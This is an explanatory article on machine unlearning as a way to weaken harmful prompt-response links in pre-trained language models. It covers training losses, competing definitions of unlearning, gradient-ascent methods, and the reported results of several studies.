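# Removing harmful behaviours from pre-trained language models by unlearning

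## How pre-trained models acquire harmful responses, and what further training changes

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses the effect of something it learned. Researchers first worked on it as a way to delete people's records from models already trained on them. In the 2020s they applied it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, where one of its uses is to remove harmful behaviour. A language model trained on internet text tends to continue a harmful prompt with a harmful answer. Unlearning trains the model a little further to weaken that link, while affecting its other abilities as little as possible. *WPN* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced one such method, describes the link as a correspondence between harmful prompts and harmful responses, or harmful correspondence for short.

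### Next-token prediction and its loss

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To generate text, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. In pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, the model predicts each next token in a very large body of text, and each prediction is compared with the token that came next.

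The cross-entropy loss measures how far off the predictions were. For a text of $T$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$ and a model with parameters $\theta$ (the adjustable numbers inside it), the loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

A token the model gave probability 0.5 adds about 0.69 to the loss, and one it gave probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. The training program computes the gradient, which is how the loss would change with each parameter, and moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Many such steps make the training text, and text like it, more probable. Some unlearning methods use gradient ascent, which takes the step in the opposite direction on text the model should unlearn.

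Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, $e^{L}$. A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens, so text with a high perplexity is improbable under the model. Researchers often use perplexity as a rough check on whether a model's output is fluent, but it can mislead. Chen and colleagues found that responses made of repeated spaces or line breaks score close to 1, the lowest possible value, and had to set the perplexity of these responses to 500 by hand.

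### Why the continuation is harmful

The cross-entropy loss has no term for harm. If people on the internet who ask how to commit a crime mostly get jokes or instructions in reply, the model with the lowest loss makes jokes and instructions probable. *Large Language Model Unlearning* (Yao, Xu and Liu, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to hurt people, where the names of weapons are among the likely next tokens in a model without later safety training.

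Pre-training data contains a fair amount of harmful text. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) sampled a million pages from each of three web collections used for pre-training (Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb) and had GPT-4 Omni classify them. It classed between 2.1 and 4.1 per cent as toxic, meaning that they promote harm or give instructions for it. A further 3.4 to 10.6 per cent discussed harmful subjects neutrally, as a news report or a medical page would. These figures are estimates, because the classifier makes mistakes. On 491 pages that experts had labelled by hand, 87 per cent of the pages it called toxic were toxic, and it caught 79 per cent of the toxic ones. Even so, a few per cent of a corpus of trillions of tokens is tens of billions of tokens.

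It is harder to establish whether this text causes the harmful answers. One of the better-documented cases is OPT, a family of models that Meta released in 2022 and that several unlearning papers later used in their experiments. *Dolma* (2024), which reviews the training data of several models, lists Reddit threads among the sources of OPT's 180 billion training tokens. *OPT* (2022) tested the largest model on 10,000 prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), a set of 100,000 prompts for measuring how readily a model produces toxic text. The OPT team sampled 25 continuations of 20 tokens for each prompt. OPT, GPT-3 Davinci and PaLM all produced more toxic continuations when the prompts were more toxic, and OPT's were the most toxic. The team suspected that the unmoderated social media text in OPT's training data was the cause. The comparison can't confirm this, because the three models differ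 in many other ways, but the suspicion fits what one would expect from the training loss.

More recent language models have the same problem. In 2025, Mendu and colleagues collected 10,376 open-ended continuations from such models and judged 26.7 per cent of them harmful, including some responses to innocent-looking prompts.

Chen and colleagues give a mild example from OPT-1.3B, an OPT model with 1.3 billion parameters. When asked "How can I start robbing cars?", the original model replies that the user must belong to the gang, go to the garage, click on a car and press "R". This reads like a forum answer about a video game, and the model may well have learned it from that kind of text. After unlearning, the model replies, "I'm not sure. You should consult a lawyer and/or the police." This answer is harmless, though not especially helpful. Some forum language remains after unlearning. In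 response to another harmful prompt, the unlearned model says the user is probably "in the wrong sub", meaning the wrong section of Reddit.

### Further training

Developers rarely release a pre-trained model as a chatbot without more training. This later training also uses a loss to adjust the parameters in small steps, but on different examples.

Supervised fine-tuning continues next-token training, with the same loss function, on a much smaller collection of prompts, each paired with a response that a person wrote or approved. This makes responses like those in the collection more probable. When the collection pairs harmful requests with refusals, the procedure is called refusal training.

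Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with people ranking several responses to the same prompt. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these rankings, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model toward responses that the reward model scores highly. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how the company produced InstructGPT by training GPT-3 on demonstrations and then with RLHF.

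Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same sort of comparisons and drops the reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) replaces the reinforcement learning with a single loss on pairs of responses. For a prompt $x$ with a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, it is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

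Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy made before training, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred response becomes more probable, and the rejected response less probable, relative to the frozen copy. The constant $\beta$ controls how closely the model stays to that copy.

Staying close to the old model matters in nearly all of this work, and the usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same tokens it is

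$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P(i) \log \frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they differ more. If one model gives two tokens the probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 and another gives them 0.5 each, the divergence is about 0.37, or about 0.51 with the models in the opposite order, so the order matters. RLHF usually adds a KL penalty to keep the model from drifting too far from its starting point while it is trained to increase reward. DPO includes this constraint through the frozen copy, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out. In unlearning, a KL term commonly keeps the model's predictions on ordinary text close to the original model's.

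Unlearning uses a forget set, which contains examples of the behaviour to be removed, and a retain set, which contains ordinary prompts and responses that help preserve the model's other behaviour during training. For harmful behaviour, the forget set usually consists of harmful prompts paired with harmful responses. In some of their experiments on OPT-1.3B, Yao and colleagues took the forget set from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public collection of questions and answers with human safety labels, and the retain set from TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy. Neither set has to come from the model's original training data. The forget set is a sample of a general kind of behaviour, so unlearning has to generalise to harmful prompts outside it.

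Thousands of responses are too many to check for harm by hand, so researchers use a judge model, a classifier that labels each pair of prompt and response as harmful or harmless. Chen and colleagues used beaver-dam-7b, both to measure their results and to choose the 500 prompts in their forget set. Any mistakes the judge makes carry over into the reported figures.

### Where unlearning came from

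The term "machine unlearning" dates from 2015, when Cao and Yang, in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*, asked how a system could forget a piece of training data and everything it had derived from that data. They wanted this for privacy and for security, since an attacker who slips false samples into the training data of a malware detector can make it less accurate until the samples' effect is removed. Deleting the samples and retraining from scratch removes that effect, but retraining Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript, took over a day. Cao and Yang rewrote the learning algorithm so that the model depended on its data only through a small number of sums. To forget a sample, they subtracted its contribution from each sum and recomputed the model, which took less than a second.

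That shortcut works for fairly simple learning algorithms, but deep neural networks have no efficient equivalent. Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019) observed in *Making AI Forget You* that for many standard models, the only way to completely remove a person's data is to retrain on the remaining data. Much of the early research that followed was on image classifiers, according to *The Unseen Threat* (2026).

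Retraining thus became the standard against which researchers judge every faster method. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, put it as a definition. Let $D$ be the training data and $F$ the part to forget. A procedure achieves unlearning if

$$\text{Unlearn}(\text{Train}(D), F) \;\text{ has the same distribution as }\; \text{Train}(D \setminus F)$$

where $D \setminus F$ is the data without $F$. The definition compares distributions because training is partly random. Two runs on identical data produce different parameters, so nobody can look at a single model and tell from its parameters whether a given record went into it. Later work mostly settles for approximate unlearning, in which the two distributions need only be close.

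Bourtoule and colleagues also tried to make retraining faster. Their method, SISA, splits the data into shards, trains one small model on each and combines the models' predictions by vote. To delete a record, SISA retrains only the model whose shard contained it, and saved intermediate states shorten that retraining. On Purchase, a simple dataset, SISA was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining over eight deletion requests and lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. It scaled poorly to ImageNet, a large image collection, where it was only 1.36 times as fast and top-5 accuracy (the share of images whose true label is among the model's five best guesses) fell by 19.45 percentage points. Starting from an already trained network could reduce that loss.

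### Why language models can't meet that standard

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, call retraining the gold standard but note that it requires a great deal of computing and access to the entire training set. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) describes even partial retraining as prohibitively expensive for models with billions or trillions of parameters, and a developer may receive more than one unlearning request. The training corpora are also often inaccessible, as Yao and colleagues note, so a researcher who downloads a finished model usually couldn't repeat its training, regardless of budget.

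The lack of a retrained model also makes evaluation harder, because there is nothing to compare the unlearned model with. Small experiments can avoid this problem. The TOFU benchmark, for instance, fine-tunes a model on facts about invented authors and then tests whether unlearning methods can make it forget some of them. To get a proper reference model, researchers only have to repeat the fine-tuning without those facts, which takes little compute.

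The standard of retraining a model without the unwanted data is poorly suited to harmful behaviour, because nobody can list the records that taught a model to answer a harmful question. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) note in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that a capability may derive from unknown records. Even if a company deleted every toxic page and retrained, the new model could still answer some harmful questions using the same information from elsewhere in the data. Yao and colleagues did not use this standard in their own work, and asked only that responses to harmful prompts move as far as possible from the harmful ones.

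Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, object to that move. They accept that frontier models are too costly to retrain, but argue that this doesn't justify redefining unlearning. They say a paper without a retrained model should either justify a substitute, such as a smaller retraining study or a copy of the model saved before it was trained on the data in question, or claim something other than machine unlearning. They are right that a change in outputs is weaker evidence than a match with a retrained model. For harmful behaviour, though, outputs are most of the evidence researchers have, and readers have to check more than a method's headline figure.

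The first question is whether the model stops giving harmful responses, both to prompts in the forget set and to new ones. The second is what else the model loses, since a model that outputs only blank spaces is harmless but useless. Xu and colleagues treat these as separate kinds of evidence, efficacy and utility. Neither shows whether the change lasts when someone trains the model further or deliberately tries to bring the behaviour back.

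## What unlearning is meant to remove

Unlearning can target the influence of particular training data, a body of knowledge, or the harmful correspondence. A model can lose one of these and keep the others. Suppose a forum thread in the training data explains how to pick locks. If a developer removes the thread's influence, the model behaves as if it had never seen the thread, though it may have learned lock-picking from other pages. If the model loses the body of knowledge, it can't explain lock-picking even to a trainee locksmith. If it loses only the harmful correspondence, it won't help a user get into his neighbour's flat, but it can still explain how a lock works.

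Researchers usually try to remove the influence of particular data because someone has a right to have it deleted. *Machine Unlearning of Pre-trained Large Language Models* (Yao, Chien and colleagues, 2024) starts from the legal "right to be forgotten" and compares seven methods on scientific papers, books and code.

Studies that try to remove a body of knowledge often use WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous topics in biology, chemistry and computer security. In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained Zephyr-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, to shift its representations of hazardous texts along a fixed random direction. Representations are the vectors of numbers a model holds for a text at each layer. The model's accuracy on WMDP fell from 54.4 to 25.6 per cent, about what guessing among four options would give. On MMLU, a general test covering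 57 subjects, it fell only from 58.4 to 55.9 per cent. These scores are little evidence of whether the model would still write a threatening letter, which takes no knowledge of biology.

### Untraining and unlearning

Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, propose separate words for removing data and removing a behaviour. Untraining removes the influence of the examples in the forget set $F$ and nothing more, so its goal is the familiar one of matching a model retrained without $F$. Unlearning removes the whole pattern that those examples represent, including instances outside the forget set. If $F^{\text{full}}$ stands for all the examples in the training data $D$ that show the behaviour, the goal becomes

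$$\text{Unlearn}(\text{Train}(D), F) \approx \text{Train}(D \setminus F^{\text{full}})$$

where $\approx$ means that the two sides have nearly the same distribution. The method still receives only $F$, so it has to generalise to the examples it doesn't see.

Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate this with a model trained to recognise shapes. The forget set contains two circles and a star, and the rest of the data contains several more circles but few stars. After perfect untraining, the model still recognises the two circles, because it learned what circles look like from the others, but it no longer recognises the star. After perfect unlearning, it recognises no circles or stars.

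Whether untraining changes anything depends on how far the model memorised the examples. For an example with input $x_i$ and label $y_i$, the memorisation score is

$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr_{f \sim \text{Train}(D)}[f(x_i) = y_i] \;-\; \Pr_{f \sim \text{Train}(D \setminus \{x_i\})}[f(x_i) = y_i]$$

If models trained with the example get it right 90 per cent of the time, and models trained without it 88 per cent of the time, the score is 0.02. When every example in the forget set has a score that low, a retrained model would do about as well on them, so untraining should leave the model as it is. A typical harmful forum reply probably resembles thousands of others, so removing the influence of 500 of them would change very little, and the harmful behaviour would remain.

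The distinction also affects which tests make sense. Researchers often check for leftover influence with a membership inference attack, which tests whether a given text was in the training data. This suits untraining, but Triantafillou and colleagues point out that a model could pass such a test on every example in the forget set and still have the behaviour, because it learned the same thing from other examples. When the aim is to remove harmful behaviour, the forget set always holds only some of the examples that taught it. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments with corrupted training data in which methods built for untraining failed badly when the forget set was incomplete in this way.

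Removing the harmful correspondence counts as unlearning under this definition, but the fit is awkward because nobody can specify $F^{\text{full}}$ for harmful answers. Triantafillou and colleagues admit that some general capabilities have no natural subset of data to leave out. The definition therefore explains what removing a behaviour would mean, but it doesn't give researchers a model to compare theirs with.

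Researchers still disagree about what "machine unlearning" should mean. Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the term for what Triantafillou and colleagues call untraining, so the two papers recommend opposite uses of it. They largely agree that a paper should state what it is trying to remove and use tests that fit that aim. Yoon and colleagues add that a goal such as "forget harmful behaviour" is a matter of policy, because somebody has to decide what the model should and shouldn't do.

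### Four goals for harmful responses

Yao, Xu and Liu, who don't use a retrained model as their standard, start with an original model $\theta^o$ and a forget set of pairs $(x^{\text{fgt}}, y^{\text{fgt}})$, each an undesirable prompt with an undesirable output. They want an unlearned model $\theta^u$ whose output on $x^{\text{fgt}}$ is as far as possible from $y^{\text{fgt}}$. They also use a set of normal prompts and responses, which serves as the retain set. From this they derive four goals:

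- Effectiveness: on prompts in the forget set, the output should differ substantially from the undesirable one. For a harmful prompt, it should be non-harmful.
- Generalisation: the same should hold for similar prompts that the model didn't see during unlearning.
- Utility: on normal prompts, the output should stay as close as possible to the original model's.
- Low cost: the procedure should need far less computing than retraining.

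The formal statement and the first goal don't quite match. A model could swap one harmful answer for a very different harmful answer, which would be far from $y^{\text{fgt}}$ but just as dangerous. Yao, Xu and Liu handle this by making success depend on the context, so the harmful case needs a judgement of harm as well as a measure of distance.

Generalisation and utility also conflict, and the setting includes no rule for trading one off against the other. Yao, Xu and Liu take their normal prompts from a different domain than the harmful ones, so a model could meet the utility goal by answering trivia questions as before, yet lose the ability to discuss poisons with a toxicologist.

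The forget examples don't have to come from the training data, and the harmful outputs don't have to come from the model itself, so developers can collect them from user reports or from red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad answers. Untraining only makes sense for examples in the training data, because other examples had no influence on the model to remove.

Yao, Xu and Liu count any output that isn't harmful as a success, even if it is unrelated to the question or nonsense. They treat a polite refusal as going beyond the method's goal. They assume that the developer has only bad examples, so the data doesn't show what a good answer would look like. They also argue that a developer with little money should stop harmful answers first, since one harmful answer can lose more trust than many good ones can gain.

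That was a reasonable priority for a developer with only bad examples, but the shortage of good ones is easier to fix than they assumed. In 2024, when Chen and colleagues prepared the data for WPN, 3,120 of their harmful questions had no harmless answer, so they used open models that were already aligned to write the missing answers. A developer who can do the same has little reason to settle for nonsensical answers.

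### Weakening a link, erasing knowledge and controlling outputs

Chen and colleagues also have the more modest aim of weakening the harmful correspondence by eliminating some harmful outputs. They say they aren't trying to eradicate it, because a model that completely loses certain knowledge may also lose other abilities, such as basic common-sense reasoning. In another respect, they ask for more than Yao, Xu and Liu do. They pair each training prompt with a harmless answer as well as harmful ones, and they want the model's response to move toward the harmless answer rather than be blank.

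"Weaken" is an honest word for what a few hundred training examples can do, but it doesn't set a pass mark. A method that lowered the harmful rate from 60 to 55 per cent would also have weakened the correspondence. Xu and colleagues suggest a stricter form for such claims. A researcher measures the remaining influence of the target, $V$, the performance the model has kept, $Q$, and how much its unrelated behaviour has changed, $D$. Before testing, the researcher fixes three limits, and the method passes only if

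$$V \le \epsilon, \qquad Q \ge \eta, \qquad D \le \kappa$$

under every condition tested. The limits are still a matter of choice, but a researcher who sets them in advance can't adjust them to fit the results.

In *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (September 2026), Li, Li and colleagues split their experiments into "specific knowledge erasure" and "safe output control". For knowledge erasure, they trained the model on descriptive statements about hazardous concepts, using a loss that disrupts its representations of them, and tested it with WMDP questions on biology and computer security. For output control, they generated descriptive statements about the things named in harmful requests and trained on those statements with gradient ascent. They then checked how the model replied to harmful requests, including disguised ones.

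The forget sets in the two experiments look rather alike, since both consist of descriptive statements. The experiments differ mainly in the loss and the test. Multiple-choice questions test whether the model can recognise a fact, while harmful requests test what it will write. A model can change a great deal on one test and very little on the other. Li and colleagues also require the harmful output to stay improbable after further training, which is not among the four goals of Yao, Xu and Liu.

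### Blanks, refusals and inferred facts

The definitions differ most clearly on unusual models. For example, a model that answers everything with blanks fully meets the effectiveness and generalisation goals but fails on utility. Yao, Xu and Liu saw something close to this in 2023 when they applied gradient ascent alone to OPT-1.3B. After about 1,000 batches of training examples, the model answered harmful prompts with whitespace or gibberish. Its answers to normal prompts had also broken down, and when asked which language people in Europe speak, it repeatedly printed the word "Answer".

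A model that output blanks only in response to harmful prompts would meet all four goals. It would fail as untraining, though, because a model retrained without the forget set would still respond to those prompts with sentences. Yoon and colleagues similarly point out that a model that refuses every question on the forgotten subject scores very well on tests that reward low overlap with the correct answer, even though a retrained model would often get part of the answer right.

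Blank replies also don't show that the knowledge is gone. Some multiple-choice tests ignore what the model writes and only compare the probabilities it gives to the letters A, B, C and D. A model that prints only spaces could still give the correct letter the highest probability of the four.

A model can lose the harmful correspondence, at least for the prompts it refuses, and still retain the body of knowledge. Xu and colleagues call this behavioural suppression when the target's influence may still be recoverable, and say that refusal alone doesn't establish removal. How much this matters depends on who has the model. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers mainly needs the replies to be harmless. If it publishes the parameters, other people can train the model further, so the company also needs to know whether the change would survive that training.

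A model may also be able to infer a fact it was meant to forget. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that must forget that Paris is the capital of France should also stop producing the statement that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. If it retains that fact and the fact that the tower is in Paris, it can infer the missing fact in one step. If the aim is to remove knowledge, unlearning then fails, or at best half succeeds. If the aim is untraining, the inference is allowed as long as a retrained model could make it too. If the aim is to remove the harmful correspondence, which concerns only responses, the inference matters only if it leads to a harmful response.

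Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, explain why better data deletion doesn't solve this problem. A developer could remove every copyrighted picture of Spiderman from the training data, retrain the model, and still get pictures that resemble Spiderman, because generative models combine what they have learned into things that weren't in the training data. They conclude that removing information from a model's parameters can't guarantee anything about its outputs. This is a reason to test outputs directly for harmful responses, even if a developer has also deleted data.

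Yoon and colleagues give an example where testing a model only on the original questions would be too lenient. Suppose a company trains a model on worked mathematical solutions it had no right to use, and later has to make the model unlearn them. If the model then fails on those problems but still solves many other hard ones, the solutions may have left it with a general skill. Unlearning should remove that skill too, unless the model would have had it without the solutions. Similarly, a model could stop giving the harmful answers in its forget set but keep the general ability to produce others like them, which is why the generalisation goal matters.

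### Concepts with harmful and harmless uses

Much of the knowledge that could help someone do harm also has ordinary uses. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that must not help with bomb-making should lose only step-by-step instructions or also broadly relevant chemistry. Removing the chemistry would make the model safer in one respect but much less useful to a chemistry student. Removing the harmful correspondence looks like the better choice, since in principle it leaves the chemistry intact, but it is hard in practice because the training has to separate two kinds of request that the model processes in very similar ways.

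*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, October 2026) gives three reasons for the similarity between hazardous and harmless requests in a technical field. Both kinds of request use the same vocabulary. A model's early and middle layers therefore represent them in much the same way, and the differences appear mostly in later layers. Models also store more features than they have dimensions, so the same neurons serve several unrelated concepts. For all three reasons, training that makes hazardous text less probable can also damage harmless answers.

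Ronchetti's method tries to keep the training away from the parts of the model that harmless questions use. He ran 2,076 harmless questions through the model, each the counterpart of a hazardous one, and recorded the vectors that entered certain weight matrices in its later layers. For each matrix $W$, he found the few directions that accounted for 95 per cent of the vectors' squared length. If the columns of $V$ are those directions, the matrix

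$$P = I - VV^{\top}$$

removes them from any vector. Ronchetti then trained the model by gradient ascent on 800 passages of hazardous text about computer security, and applied each change $\Delta W$ as $\Delta W P$. For a vector $h$ made up entirely of the protected directions, $Ph = 0$, so

$$(W + \Delta W P)\,h = Wh$$

and the layer treats $h$ exactly as before. The protected directions took up about 8 per cent of the dimensions, which left plenty of room for the training. The guarantee covers only those directions in the matrices he changed. It doesn't extend to the whole of every harmless question, or to whether the final answer is correct.

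He tested the result on 519 new pairs of questions from ConceptGuard, a benchmark that matches hazardous requests with harmless ones. Before unlearning, Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, complied with 93 of the hazardous requests (17.92 per cent). Afterwards it complied with 8 (1.54 per cent), a fall of 91.4 per cent. It still complied with all the harmless requests, though that score measures only whether the model answered, not how good its answers were.

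The model's knowledge barely changed. Its accuracy on 1,987 multiple-choice questions about hazardous computer security fell from 49.32 to 48.01 per cent, still almost twice the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Ronchetti concludes that the method mainly steers the model toward refusing and leaves the hazardous facts in place. Someone who had narrowed a problem down to a few options could still use the model to pick the right one.

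This result is odd because the training data was the sort one would use to remove knowledge. The 800 passages were technical text and contained no refusals. Ronchetti suggests that Qwen3.5-4B already gave refusals a fair probability, so when the technical continuations became less probable, refusals took their place. His results on SmolLM3-3B fit this explanation. That model complied with 98.8 per cent of hazardous requests before unlearning and with nearly all of them afterwards. The method seems to have amplified whatever tendency to refuse each model already had, which was very little in SmolLM3-3B.

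Hazardous knowledge did fall in one of the four models he tested, IBM's Granite-4.2-3B. Its accuracy on the hazardous questions dropped from 38.4 to 28.1 per cent, but its MMLU score also dropped, from 52.4 to 32.3 per cent. Dang and colleagues did much better with Zephyr-7B, so the trade-off isn't always this severe. But they used a different model, method and retain set, and measured general ability with MMLU, which can miss damage to the harmless knowledge closest to the hazardous kind.

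The 91.4 per cent figure needs some caution because it comes from Qwen3.5-4B, which gave the best result of the four models. Compliance in Google's Gemma-3-4B-IT fell only from 30.6 to 23.3 per cent. Ronchetti reports a second comparison for Qwen3.5-4B on the same 519 pairs, in which compliance fell from 22.5 to 3.9 per cent, a drop of about 83 per cent. When harmless text came before the hazardous request, the unlearned model complied with up to 15.8 per cent of requests, compared with up to 37.4 per cent for the original. He didn't compare his method with other published unlearning methods, and all four models are small. Still, the difference between the change in compliance and the change in knowledge is too large for these limitations to explain.

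Even a perfect separation of hazardous and harmless requests would not prevent some harmful uses. Bogen and colleagues compare generative AI to the personal computer, which people can use to commit fraud or to write a musical. A technical method can't anticipate everything a person might do with an output. Someone with a bad purpose may ask an ordinary chemistry question and get an ordinary answer, neither of which is harmful by itself. A judge model that reads only the prompt and the response would label the pair harmless, and unlearning would have no harmful correspondence to remove.

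## Methods that lower the probability of harmful responses

The most direct way to weaken the harmful correspondence is to make the responses in the forget set less probable. Gradient ascent does this by updating the model to increase its loss on those responses, whereas ordinary training reduces the loss. It works quickly but tends to ruin the model, and most later methods of this kind try to limit the damage.

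### One step of gradient ascent

Suppose that after a harmful prompt the model has only three possible next tokens. One begins a harmful response and has probability 0.7. The others have probabilities 0.2 and 0.1. A language model computes these probabilities from a score for each token, called a logit, using the softmax function:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If $h$ is the harmful token, its loss is $-\log p_h$, and the gradient of that loss with respect to each logit is

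$$\frac{\partial(-\log p_h)}{\partial z_i} = \begin{cases} p_h - 1 & \text{if } i = h \\ p_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Ordinary training subtracts this gradient from the logits, which makes $h$ more probable. Gradient ascent adds it. With a step size of 1, the harmful token's logit falls by 0.3 and the other two rise by 0.2 and 0.1. To get the new probabilities, multiply each old one by $e$ to the power of its logit's change:

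$$0.7e^{-0.3} \approx 0.519, \qquad 0.2e^{0.2} \approx 0.244, \qquad 0.1e^{0.1} \approx 0.111$$

These add up to about 0.873, and dividing each by that total gives 0.59, 0.28 and 0.13.

The loss doesn't specify a better reply. The probability that the harmful token loses goes to other tokens that were already likely, mostly to the likeliest of them. After five steps, the harmful token's probability has fallen to about 0.02 and the second token's has risen to 0.89. The third token's rose to 0.18 and then returned to 0.10. If the second token begins a different harmful response, gradient ascent has made that response much more probable.

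The gradient on the harmful token's logit has size $1 - p_h$, where $p_h$ is the token's probability, so it grows as the token becomes less likely. It rises from 0.3 at the first step to 0.98 after the fifth, when the token's probability is only 0.02. The gradient is smallest when the model is most likely to produce the harmful token. At a probability of 0.99, it is only 0.01.

In this small example each logit can change independently, so the extra pushes are harmless. A real model computes its logits for every prompt from the same parameters, so large changes to those parameters alter its replies to everything else. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the result catastrophic collapse. When they used gradient ascent to make a model forget 1 per cent of the invented authors in TOFU, the model came closest to a retrained one at the sixth training step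 and then got much worse. Stopping at the best step would help, but they found that this step varied from task to task with no clear pattern.

### Adding mismatched answers and a KL term

In 2023, Yao and colleagues combined gradient ascent with two other losses, one to give the model something else to say and one to protect its normal replies. Let $\ell(x, y; \theta)$ be the cross-entropy loss summed over the tokens of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The model trains on

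$$L = \epsilon_1 L_{\text{fgt}} + \epsilon_2 L_{\text{rdn}} + \epsilon_3 L_{\text{nor}}$$

where the three parts are

$$L_{\text{fgt}} = -\sum_{(x^{\text{fgt}},\, y^{\text{fgt}})} \ell(x^{\text{fgt}}, y^{\text{fgt}}; \theta)$$

$$L_{\text{rdn}} = \sum_{x^{\text{fgt}}} \frac{1}{|Y^{\text{rdn}}|} \sum_{y^{\text{rdn}} \in Y^{\text{rdn}}} \ell(x^{\text{fgt}}, y^{\text{rdn}}; \theta)$$

$$L_{\text{nor}} = \sum_{(x^{\text{nor}},\, y^{\text{nor}})} \sum_i D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\theta^o}(\cdot \mid x^{\text{nor}}, y^{\text{nor}}_{<i}) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x^{\text{nor}}, y^{\text{nor}}_{<i})\big)$$

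$L_{\text{fgt}}$ is the usual loss with its sign reversed, so lowering it is gradient ascent on the harmful responses. $L_{\text{rdn}}$ is the usual loss on harmful prompts from the forget set paired with irrelevant answers from the retain set, so a question about hurting people might be paired with a sentence about American presidents. $L_{\text{nor}}$ compares the model with the original, $\theta^o$, at each position $i$ of a normal response. The original model comes first in the KL divergence, so the penalty is heaviest when the new model gives a very low probability to a token that had a high probability under the original. The constants $\epsilon_1$, $\epsilon_2$ and $\epsilon_3$ weight the three losses.

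Yao and colleagues computed the losses only on the tokens of the response. Including the prompt's tokens worked much less well.

They give two reasons for training on mismatched answers. First, a model can stop producing a harmful answer either because it has lost that answer or because it can no longer write coherent text. The mismatched answers are irrelevant but grammatical, so training on them should discourage the loss of coherence. Second, they can help training progress when the gradient on the harmful answer is very small, though only if the gradient on the mismatched answer happens to point the right way.

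In their experiments on OPT-1.3B, a high loss on the forget set was a poor indicator of whether the model had stopped giving harmful answers. The loss passed 60 after about 200 batches, but harmful replies continued until about 1,000. They therefore recommend training for three to five times as many batches after the loss rises sharply. This is probably because the loss measures only the exact responses in the forget set. Those can become almost impossible while other harmful replies remain likely, as with the second token in the example above.

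Preserving normal replies turned out to be harder than removing harmful ones. Cross-entropy training on normal answers didn't protect them well, and the KL term worked best. Yao and colleagues also found that the retain set should have the same format as the forget set. If the forget set contains questions and answers and the retain set contains pages from novels, the model can learn to produce nonsense in response to any question, even a harmless one.

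The table gives results on 200 prompts from the forget set and 200 new harmful prompts from the same collection. Diversity is the share of output tokens that are unique, so a reply made of one repeated character scores close to zero. Both versions of the method include the KL term.

| Model and training | Harmful rate, forget set | Diversity, forget set | Harmful rate, new prompts | Diversity, new prompts |
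|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B, original | 47% | 0.787 | 53% | 0.804 |
| OPT-1.3B, ascent | 1% | 0.118 | 3% | 0.101 |
| OPT-1.3B, ascent and mismatch | 6% | 0.832 | 7% | 0.818 |
| OPT-2.7B, original | 52.5% | 0.823 | 52.5% | 0.809 |
| OPT-2.7B, ascent | 1.5% | 0.206 | 4% | 0.271 |
| OPT-2.7B, ascent and mismatch | 3% | 0.275 | 4% | 0.218 |
| Llama 2 7B, original | 54% | 0.355 | 51.5% | 0.358 |
| Llama 2 7B, ascent | 2% | 0.953 | 1% | 0.955 |
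| Llama 2 7B, ascent and mismatch | 1% | 0.240 | 3% | 0.167 |

The harmful rate fell to a few per cent in every case, including on new but similar prompts. On OPT-1.3B, ascent without mismatched answers cut the harmful rate from 47 to 1 per cent, but the diversity score fell from 0.787 to 0.118 because most of the replies were whitespace or nonsense. Adding mismatched answers gave a harmful rate of 6 per cent and a diversity score of 0.832.

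The apparent success of mismatched answers in protecting OPT-1.3B's language may be due to the learning rate alone, which was ten times lower in the version that used them. On OPT-2.7B, where the learning rate was the same, mismatched answers left diversity almost as low as before. On Llama 2 7B, they lowered diversity from 0.953 to 0.240. The score of 0.953 is hard to interpret, since a very short reply or a string of unrelated words would also contain few repeats.

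Part of the fall in the harmful rate may not require gradient ascent. When Yao and colleagues trained OPT-2.7B on text from books without gradient ascent, its harmful rate on the forget set fell from 52.5 to 15 per cent. The same training lowered the rate only to 34.5 per cent for OPT-1.3B and barely changed it for Llama 2 7B. For some models, comparing the unlearned model only with the original therefore overstates the effect of unlearning.

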